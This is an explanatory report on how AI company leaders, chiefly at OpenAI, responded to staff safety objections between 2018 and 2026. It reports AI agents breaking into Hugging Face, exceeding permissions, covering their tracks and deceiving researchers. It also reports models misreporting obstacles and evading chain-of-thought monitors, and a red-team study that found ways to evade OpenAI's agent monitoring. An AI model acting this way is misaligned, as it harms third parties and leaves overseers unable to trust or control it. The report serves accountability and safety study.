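# How AI company leaders have responded to safety objections from their own staff

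## What an internal safety objection is and who answers it

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to look for ways those systems could do harm. Some of these employees, and some of their colleagues in engineering and policy, have told their managers that a launch was premature or that security was weak. Others have complained that promised resources never arrived, or that a change of corporate structure would loosen the restraints on the company. Some leaders responded by withdrawing a product or changing a plan. Others agreed but did little, or went ahead regardless. In the harsher cases, they broke up the team, dismissed the person who objected, or used contracts to keep former staff quiet. Much of the public record concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but Google and Microsoft have also had disputes.

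### Who can stop a release

Before a company releases a new model, product heads usually propose the launch and push for a date, safety reviewers test the model and give advice, and the chief executive decides. The board of directors can step in. The details differ between companies, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, describes one such division of powers in detail.

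Under that policy, staff test frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones, but it cannot block anything. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. It can also decide without the group because, OpenAI says, the group has no power to "filibuster."

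Much of what employees worry about falls outside this process because the policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An employee who thinks a chatbot is bad for lonely teenagers has to raise that elsewhere in the company. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the policy or a problem with how the company applies it, and may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. These options are more useful to someone who believes managers broke the rules than to someone who believes the rules are too lax.

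The chief executive answers to the board, which has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 and made it independent of management that September, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee and the full board authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. A year later, OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business and needed two state attorneys general not to object. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI affirmed that the committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. It also promised the committee an effective right of approval over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. Directors deciding such matters must consider only OpenAI's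 mission, not shareholders' returns. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

These powers are stronger than those in the Preparedness Framework of six months earlier, which let the committee review decisions and demand reports but left reversing decisions to the full board. In an interview that Fortune (2025) published, Kolter said the committee could request delays but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Company leadership, whose decisions the committee reviews, briefs it on safety tests, although the committee also meets representatives of the safety teams.

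An older body, the Deployment Safety Board, brought OpenAI together with Microsoft, its lead investor, to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. Public knowledge of the board comes mainly from journalism. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, describes a test that Microsoft ran on Indian users of its Bing search engine in 2022. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. If the account is right, the board could not enforce its right to approve releases against a partner that could run the model itself.

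Charts of formal powers also leave out deadlines, which can limit a safety review even if nobody overrules the reviewer. In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for the model GPT-4o, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new testing procedure, according to three unnamed people who spoke to reporters for an article that the Sun Journal carried.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and European Union law, still refers to the older Preparedness Framework for release decisions. But OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a software company, during testing, and another model in development had come close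 to the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

### What counts as an objection

An internal safety objection is a concern about harm, security or risk that an employee raises with colleagues, managers or the board in order to change a decision. A pay dispute falls outside this definition because it concerns the terms of employment. So does a quarrel between two executives over rank, even if one of them runs the safety team. A leak can contain the same warning as an objection, but it goes to someone outside the company. Political protest is harder to separate, but employees who protest usually object to the company's choice of customers or causes, whatever the quality of the product.

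One person can do several of these things. An engineer might warn a manager in March and call a reporter in June. If the company dismisses the engineer in July, it can give the call as the reason, even if the engineer believes it was the warning. Distinguishing the objection from the leak at least lets readers ask which one the company was punishing.

Objections to military contracts do not always fit the definition of a safety objection. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and argued that Google should stay out of the business of war. If a researcher told managers that the software mistook civilians for fighters too often to be fit for use, that would plainly be a safety objection, and better software would answer it. But most of the people who signed the letter would still have opposed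 the project if the software had been better. Their complaint was closer to political protest, though the two kinds of objection overlap, since people who oppose a weapon that works perfectly are also worried about harm. Maven is therefore a borderline case, useful mostly as an early example of leaders giving way.

The other hard case is an executive's complaint that the chief executive is not honest, which is sometimes just a personal conflict. GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* recounts that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being candid with it, then rehired him under pressure from staff and Microsoft. A complaint about candor becomes a safety objection when the person making it can point to a safety decision that false information would distort. For example, the complaint qualifies if the chief executive falsely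 told directors that a safety review had taken place, because a board can't properly decide whether to halt a release if it doesn't know what it is releasing. If the chief executive promised the same job to two people, the complaint is a grievance about management.

### What happened to the decision, and what happened to the person

We can sort the episodes by asking two questions. The first is whether leaders changed the decision fully, partly or not at all. Accommodation means that they changed it, at least partly, in the direction the objector asked for. Override means that they knew of the objection and went ahead anyway. If the warning never reached them, the reporting channel failed, and the episode doesn't count as an override. A leader who promises more staff or computing power but doesn't provide it has not changed the decision.

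The second question is whether the objector kept the job, lost influence, left or was dismissed. Removal means that the objector lost the job, post or authority from which they raised the objection, whatever the company's stated or actual reason. It takes further evidence to call a removal retaliation, meaning that the company imposed it because of the objection, or to call the stated reason a pretext, meaning that it was not the real one.

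How a company responds to a safety concern about a model may not show how it treats its safety staff, as events at OpenAI in autumn 2026 illustrate. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that on September 28 the company confirmed it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on safety. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on tests of whether it behaves as people intend. Within days OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They say it punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information; NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts. Judged only by its decision on the model,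 OpenAI would seem unusually responsive to its safety staff, though the dismissals might suggest the opposite. After losing their jobs, the three published recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators, and OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations.

### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence in these disputes is a document or an admission, such as a signed memorandum or a company's confirmation that it shelved a model. Next best are accounts of the same event from several independent sources. The weakest evidence is one party's word, which makes up much of the record.

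OpenAI's memorandum with California is top-grade evidence that establishes what the Safety and Security Committee may do, but it doesn't show whether the committee has done it. The account of hurried GPT-4o tests belongs in the middle grade, probably toward the bottom, because its three sources spoke anonymously, for fear of retaliation, and readers cannot check how independent they were of one another. The Indian article about the Bing test repeats the story without adding a source, so the claim is as strong as the New Yorker's own interviews and documents.

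In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) partly supports this claim by naming ten people besides Kokotajlo who had left, which accounts for most of the 14 or so departures. Kokotajlo is the only source for the starting figure of 30 and for the explanation that people were "individually giving up," and acknowledged being unable to speak for all of them.

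The grades therefore apply to single claims. In the 2026 dismissals, both sides agree that OpenAI ended the three researchers' employment, so that fact is as certain as anything in the record. They disagree about the reason, and neither side's account has been independently confirmed.

### Main episodes, 2018 to 2026

- **June 2018:** Google tells staff that it will not renew its Project Maven contract.
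- **December 2020:** Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, leaves after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Google calls it a resignation, Gebru a firing.
- **December 2020:** Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, leaves and later founds the rival company Anthropic with former colleagues.
- **2022:** Microsoft reportedly tests GPT-4 in India without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board.
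- **February 2023:** Microsoft launches Bing Chat and within days limits the length of conversations, after users report hostile answers.
- **March 2023:** Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society team during wider layoffs.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires Altman, who returns within days.
- **March 2024:** Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, takes warnings about the image generator Copilot Designer to a federal regulator and to Microsoft's board.
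- **April 2024:** OpenAI dismisses the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks.
- **May 2024:** OpenAI releases GPT-4o after what some of its safety staff describe as rushed testing.
- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI, which dissolves the "superalignment" team they led, a group working on control of AI more capable than people.
- **May 2024:** OpenAI releases former employees from contract terms that barred them from criticizing it.
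- **October 2024:** OpenAI disbands its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for human-level AI.
- **April 2025:** Twelve former OpenAI employees ask a court to hear their case against its for-profit conversion.
- **October 2025:** California and Delaware let a revised restructuring of OpenAI proceed, with conditions on safety.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI reportedly disbands the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records.
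- **July 2026:** More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies sign an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI pauses some training after the Hugging Face break-in.
- **September 28, 2026:** OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **Around October 1, 2026:** OpenAI dismisses the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

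## When leaders changed course

AI companies have shelved a model, paused training and given up a military contract while their own employees were asking for similar steps. Such a decision counts as an accommodation only if leaders changed course, moved toward what staff asked for, and did so at least partly because of the objection. The last condition is the hardest to establish because executives seldom explain in public why they changed their minds, and those who do will usually prefer to credit the company's tests rather than objections from its staff.

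Accommodations also differ in how much they concede and how long they last. Leaders may do everything the objectors asked (full accommodation) or only some of it, for example by releasing a model to fewer customers (partial). They may halt work and later resume it (temporary), or make a promise meant to last and then withdraw it (reversed). A temporary halt can still give objectors what they wanted, as when staff ask managers to wait for a safeguard and managers wait until it is ready.

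### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Google's retreat from Project Maven is a borderline case, but the evidence about its cause is unusually good. The employees who signed the 2018 letter asked Google to cancel the Pentagon contract and adopt a policy against ever building technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. According to Kate Conger's report of the meeting for Gizmodo, *Google Plans Not to Renew Its Contract for Project Maven* (2018), Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is close to an admission that the protest worked, although "backlash" covers bad press as well as angry staff, and much of the press's material came from staff.

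Google gave the signers part of what they wanted, but it kept working on Maven until the contract ran out. A week after Greene's announcement, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of principles, *AI at Google* (2018), in which he pledged that the company would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas.

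Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In *Responsible AI* (2025), James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Google had therefore only partly accommodated the Maven signers, and it later reversed the part meant to outlast the contract. Management could remove the pledge without consulting anyone, and by 2025 many of the signers no longer had any way to enforce it.

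### The Hugging Face breach and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

OpenAI changed course in 2026 after a failure in its own research. That summer the company was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own) try to build working attacks on software. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named and has since deactivated. The break-in was the most serious of several incidents. NPR describes OpenAI agents that hacked into companies, communicated with one another without authorization and tried to cover their tracks.

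*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company later recreated the situation. OpenAI placed decoy targets near the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, never did. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that similar conditions would probably have produced another breach.

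In July, after the breach, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined "pacing" in this sense, according to a later letter by Wang and two colleagues. "Pacing the Frontier" was addressed to the public and to all the companies, but it was also partly an internal objection because its signers were trying to change their own employers' decisions.

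OpenAI slowed its work on frontier models. It stopped them from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored these uses one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on Astra until it had the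 stronger safeguards the framework required at this level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI gave the fullest explanation on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that it now required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. It cited the Hugging Face breach, the early evidence about Astra and the speed of its own research. It used the letter's word in the title but mentioned neither the letter nor any objection from staff. The shared word is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew about the letter, but not that the letter influenced their decisions.

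The hold on the large training run ended on August 28, ten days after the post, once OpenAI had put new security requirements in place. By then some work on Astra had been on hold for several weeks. On September 1 the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

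By the letter's standard, this was at most a temporary accommodation. OpenAI slowed its most advanced work while it improved the safeguards, which is roughly what "pacing" meant. Those weeks may not have been enough for safety to catch up, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were ready, even though it wanted to launch the model.

### What the chief executives promised

Anthropic took a different position days before OpenAI announced its August measures. It insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had commercial reasons to choose its words carefully.

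By late September OpenAI's Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown and was warning that companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. Such a call requires little of chief executives unless their own companies slow down too. OpenAI had already slowed down for some weeks, and it would soon pause again.

On September 12, Altman made a more specific commitment that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving more access to outside evaluators, independent organizations that test a company's models and examine its safety practices. Many people working on AI safety wanted this, but it does not in itself slow AI development. As a reply to "Pacing the Frontier," it was still only a promise, and it offered the signers something useful but different from their main request.

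### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was its clearest change of course that year. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at handling long tasks without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the tests. The model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, in some cases by opening apps without permission.

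GPT-6.1 Astra showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception. Ray adds that it would go beyond the original request without checking back. Saachi Jain, the safety head, said this fault came with an improvement. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. Going beyond a request might be a nuisance in a chatbot that only answers questions, but an agent that works alone for hours with access to someone's accounts could do real damage before its owner noticed.

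The cancellation came during a wider halt. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

OpenAI clearly changed course, since it did not go ahead with the October launch. The main evidence that staff caused this is NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story that attributes the delay to concerns "voiced by its researchers." Jain's account of the test results is consistent with this. The researchers' exact recommendation is not public. They may have asked OpenAI to cancel the model, delay it or restrict who could use it.

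No one has reported that Altman or another leader wanted to launch the model and that the researchers had to talk them out of it. The release process may simply have worked as intended, with testers reporting bad results and managers acting on them. This still counts as an accommodation, because objections can come through official channels as well as from dissenters, and the researchers' findings were clearly part of the cause. But it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI's leaders treat unwelcome advice, since there is no sign that this advice was unwelcome.

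Canceling its next flagship product hurt OpenAI. The company confirmed the decision on the eve of its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson considers the cynical explanation, that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its technology had become, but doubts it because investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems. That doubt seems right, since a company that wanted publicity could have found a less damaging way to get it.

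A harder criticism is that OpenAI's strictness about GPT-6.1 Astra did not extend to GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on September 3 and kept on the market. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results for GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often appeared to recognize that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing team, pointed out that it also attacked targets it had stated were real. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and its own tests supported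 that, so either the two sets of tests measured different things or OpenAI's had missed something important.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

The cancellation applied to only one model. OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model while it worked on the faults, and it continued with other GPT-6.1 models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, reports safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra, including tests for deceiving users and ignoring warnings. GPT-6.1 Sol was also on the market by mid-November, judging by the price comparison in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

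OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. It offered the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers, businesses, universities and outside developers (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026), and charged developers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. It also added stricter safeguards against hacking, which it warned might interfere with some legitimate security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new top model than they would have under the original October plan.

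Restrictions on hacking mostly guard against people who misuse a model, whereas OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 Astra back because of what the model did on its own. The evidence on that problem is mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the new model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts.

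Jain had said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than earlier models. If GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI probably fixed much of the problem its researchers had found. But that would only bring the model back to about the standard of early September, which the British testers had already found worrying. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognize them and because more capable models need to behave better. OpenAI's headline results compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra and leave out the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot measure the improvement directly.

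Leaders therefore accommodated the researchers' objections fully for GPT-6.1 Astra, but only temporarily for the product line. This may well be what the researchers wanted, since few people whose job is testing models expect a company to stop making them.

### Monitoring and the outside testers

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of its own models. Before the breach, it had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, leaving some training and testing with tools unmonitored. In its August 18 post, it announced that it would monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and every use of Astra with tools.

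The new system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models. This substantial expense is better evidence of a real change than a promise would be.

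On October 22, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks with deep access, looking for weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood on July 21. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when their review began. This seems to conflict with the company's statement in August that its earlier monitoring had focused on such runs, unless the researchers and the company meant different kinds of run.

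In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published that month, OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had announced most of this change in August, before METR published its report, so the published report can't account for most of it. METR's testers could have influenced OpenAI earlier, since they were examining the July system, but the breach would have been reason enough without them. The October rule may go further than the August one for the strongest models, or it may just describe the same rule more briefly.

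Outside testers aren't employees, so a change they prompt doesn't by itself show that leaders accommodated staff. The two groups do depend on each other, however. Even an evaluator with access to internal records needs someone inside the company who can explain them. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for a separate METR and Redwood inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, until the company dismissed Korbak that autumn.

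### Anthropic's delay

The best-known objection at Anthropic came from Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first and largest stage of model training. Coxon resigned on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, partly because of the Hugging Face breach, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. Coxon's complaint was that the work is not strong enough to withstand the pressure on it. Coxon argued that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they think a competitor will go faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

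Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, publicly replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," though it was trying its best. Senior employees rarely say this about their current employer. Neither Coxon's statement nor Hubinger's was an internal objection to a particular decision, and it isn't publicly known what either of them had asked Anthropic's managers to do.

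Anthropic changed course less than three months later. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

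Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and there is no public evidence that a staff objection did. Some influence is quite plausible, because Coxon and Hubinger had made the subject hard to avoid and Amodei used the vocabulary of the July letter. On the three tests, the decision changed, and it changed in the direction many staff across the industry had asked for, but any link between their requests and the change is a guess.

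The move may also have been very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably this small partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay matters mainly for the security work Anthropic does in those weeks and for the example it sets.

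### What moved the leaders

Incidents explain more of the 2026 changes than anything else. OpenAI's own list of reasons supports this, as does a rough comparison with other companies. "Pacing the Frontier" had signers from several leading companies, so if the letter had been the main cause of OpenAI's summer pause, other companies would probably have slowed at about the same time. Anthropic, which unlike OpenAI had not broken into Hugging Face, said in August that it had no need to slow down. Other differences could also explain the contrast, since OpenAI had a model near its own Critical threshold and Anthropic may have had better safeguards to begin with. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that the letter alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

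Staff seem to have had the most influence when they could present their concern as a test result. The researchers who examined GPT-6.1 Astra could show managers that the model deceived people and exceeded its instructions, and OpenAI dropped the launch. The thousand signers of the letter made a broader argument about speed, which managers could accept in principle while deciding for themselves what it required. The effects of incidents and of staff can't be entirely separated, because employees investigated the Hugging Face breach, built the tests that grew out of it and would have had to explain to their managers why it mattered.

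Publicity probably influenced leaders' promises more than their decisions to pause. Altman made the commitment on outside evaluators about two months after the letter and four days after Coxon's resignation, which had drawn lawmakers' attention. OpenAI had already made its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra when the Wall Street Journal reported it. The company confirmed the decision only after that report, so the press determined when the public found out.

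No regulator is known to have ordered any of these changes. In July, after the breach, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, supports the bill, but it was not yet law. AI executives were also due at the White House the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Leaders may well have acted partly to avoid stricter rules, though this would be hard to detect from outside. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was left to the company, since a competitor with the same test results would be free to launch.

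### Whether objectors should stay

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who care about safety to quit. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had already quit.

These episodes partly support Bengio's view. Google's staff won a pledge that the company later deleted, OpenAI's summer pauses lasted weeks, and a single resignation from Anthropic may have contributed as much to the promise on outside evaluators as a letter with a thousand signatures. People who leave can also speak more freely if their contracts allow it.

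Yet the same record contains the best argument for staying at the company. Only people with access to an unreleased model can object to its release based on what it does, and if the most worried researchers leave, the company will give their tests to others, who may be slower to raise concerns. OpenAI's researchers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it, whereas the British institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the model went on sale.

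## The computing power promised to OpenAI's superalignment team

Leaders can endorse a safety concern in public and still withhold the resources their staff need to act on it. This is harder to recognize than an open refusal because no proposal has been rejected. It can also take up more of the objector's time, since an employee whose manager agrees will probably wait for the resources to arrive rather than appeal, resign or drop the matter, as they could after a refusal.

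When leaders agree with a safety concern but don't provide the resources to act on it, the shortfall can look like ordinary scarcity. AI researchers nearly always want more computing power than they get, and a team that receives half of what it requested may be doing as well as everyone else. The shortage is more suspicious if leaders promised a specific amount, had it available, and still turned down requests for it. OpenAI's superalignment team is the best-known case, and most of these conditions seem to have held there.

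### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team on July 5. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that it had no way to steer such a system or keep it from "going rogue," and that the result could be human extinction.

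The team's plan depended on computing power. The usual training methods rely on people to judge a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore wanted to build an AI researcher roughly as capable as a human one, check that it behaved as intended, then use "vast amounts of compute" to have it work on aligning more powerful systems. The checks would also take computing power, because the team planned to train misaligned models on purpose and test whether its methods detected them.

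OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." It called the new team its main research bet, but it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute. Leike wrote at the time that 20% "is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The announcement's named authors were Leike and Sutskever, the two people who would depend most on the promise.

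### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and the superalignment team's regular allocation was far below 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning access to chips beyond their budget. Leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

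The team had about 25 people left when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. It had produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had kept the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work gave Kahn this account. They had good reason to stay anonymous, because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares in OpenAI, or both, and they took a risk by talking. They agreed on the main point, named the executives involved, and described a budgeting process that OpenAI could easily have contradicted if they had invented it. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes a separate TechCrunch report in which someone on the team also said that leaders often denied requests for compute.

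This is strong evidence by the standards of these disputes, but it has weaknesses that more anonymous sources of the same kind wouldn't fix. TechCrunch's source may have been one of Kahn's. People whose team has just been dissolved have reason to be angry at management. Estimating a team's share of compute also requires knowing the company's total. Team members would certainly have known when a request was turned down, but it is less clear how many had seen company-wide figures. They would hardly need exact figures, though, to tell a small share from a fifth.

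The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and, after Altman's return, stopped working at the company. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. The disagreement suggests that the sources hadn't agreed on a story beforehand. If the shortage was there from the start, OpenAI failed to deliver even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was running the team. That makes the pledge look less serious, but it also makes it less likely that leaders were punishing the team for his vote.

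### Leike's resignation

Leike gave the only account by a named member of the team. In posts on May 17, 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own departure, Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place in the world to do this research. He said he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He ended by urging OpenAI's employees to change the culture themselves and said he was counting on them.

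Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute." The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* adds that he wanted OpenAI to devote far more capacity to preparing for the next generations of models. Leike did not mention the 20% pledge. His "sometimes" also suggests a milder problem than the routine refusals Kahn's sources described, but he had just left the company and may still have owned part of it, so he had reasons to be careful.

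Leike's posts show that the dispute was over safety as well as budget. He had told leaders that their priorities were dangerous, and the requests for compute were a practical way of asking them to change those priorities. Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and left the same week, wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial," and he made no complaint.

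### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The source could think of at least three possible schedules: 5% a year for four years, 20% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

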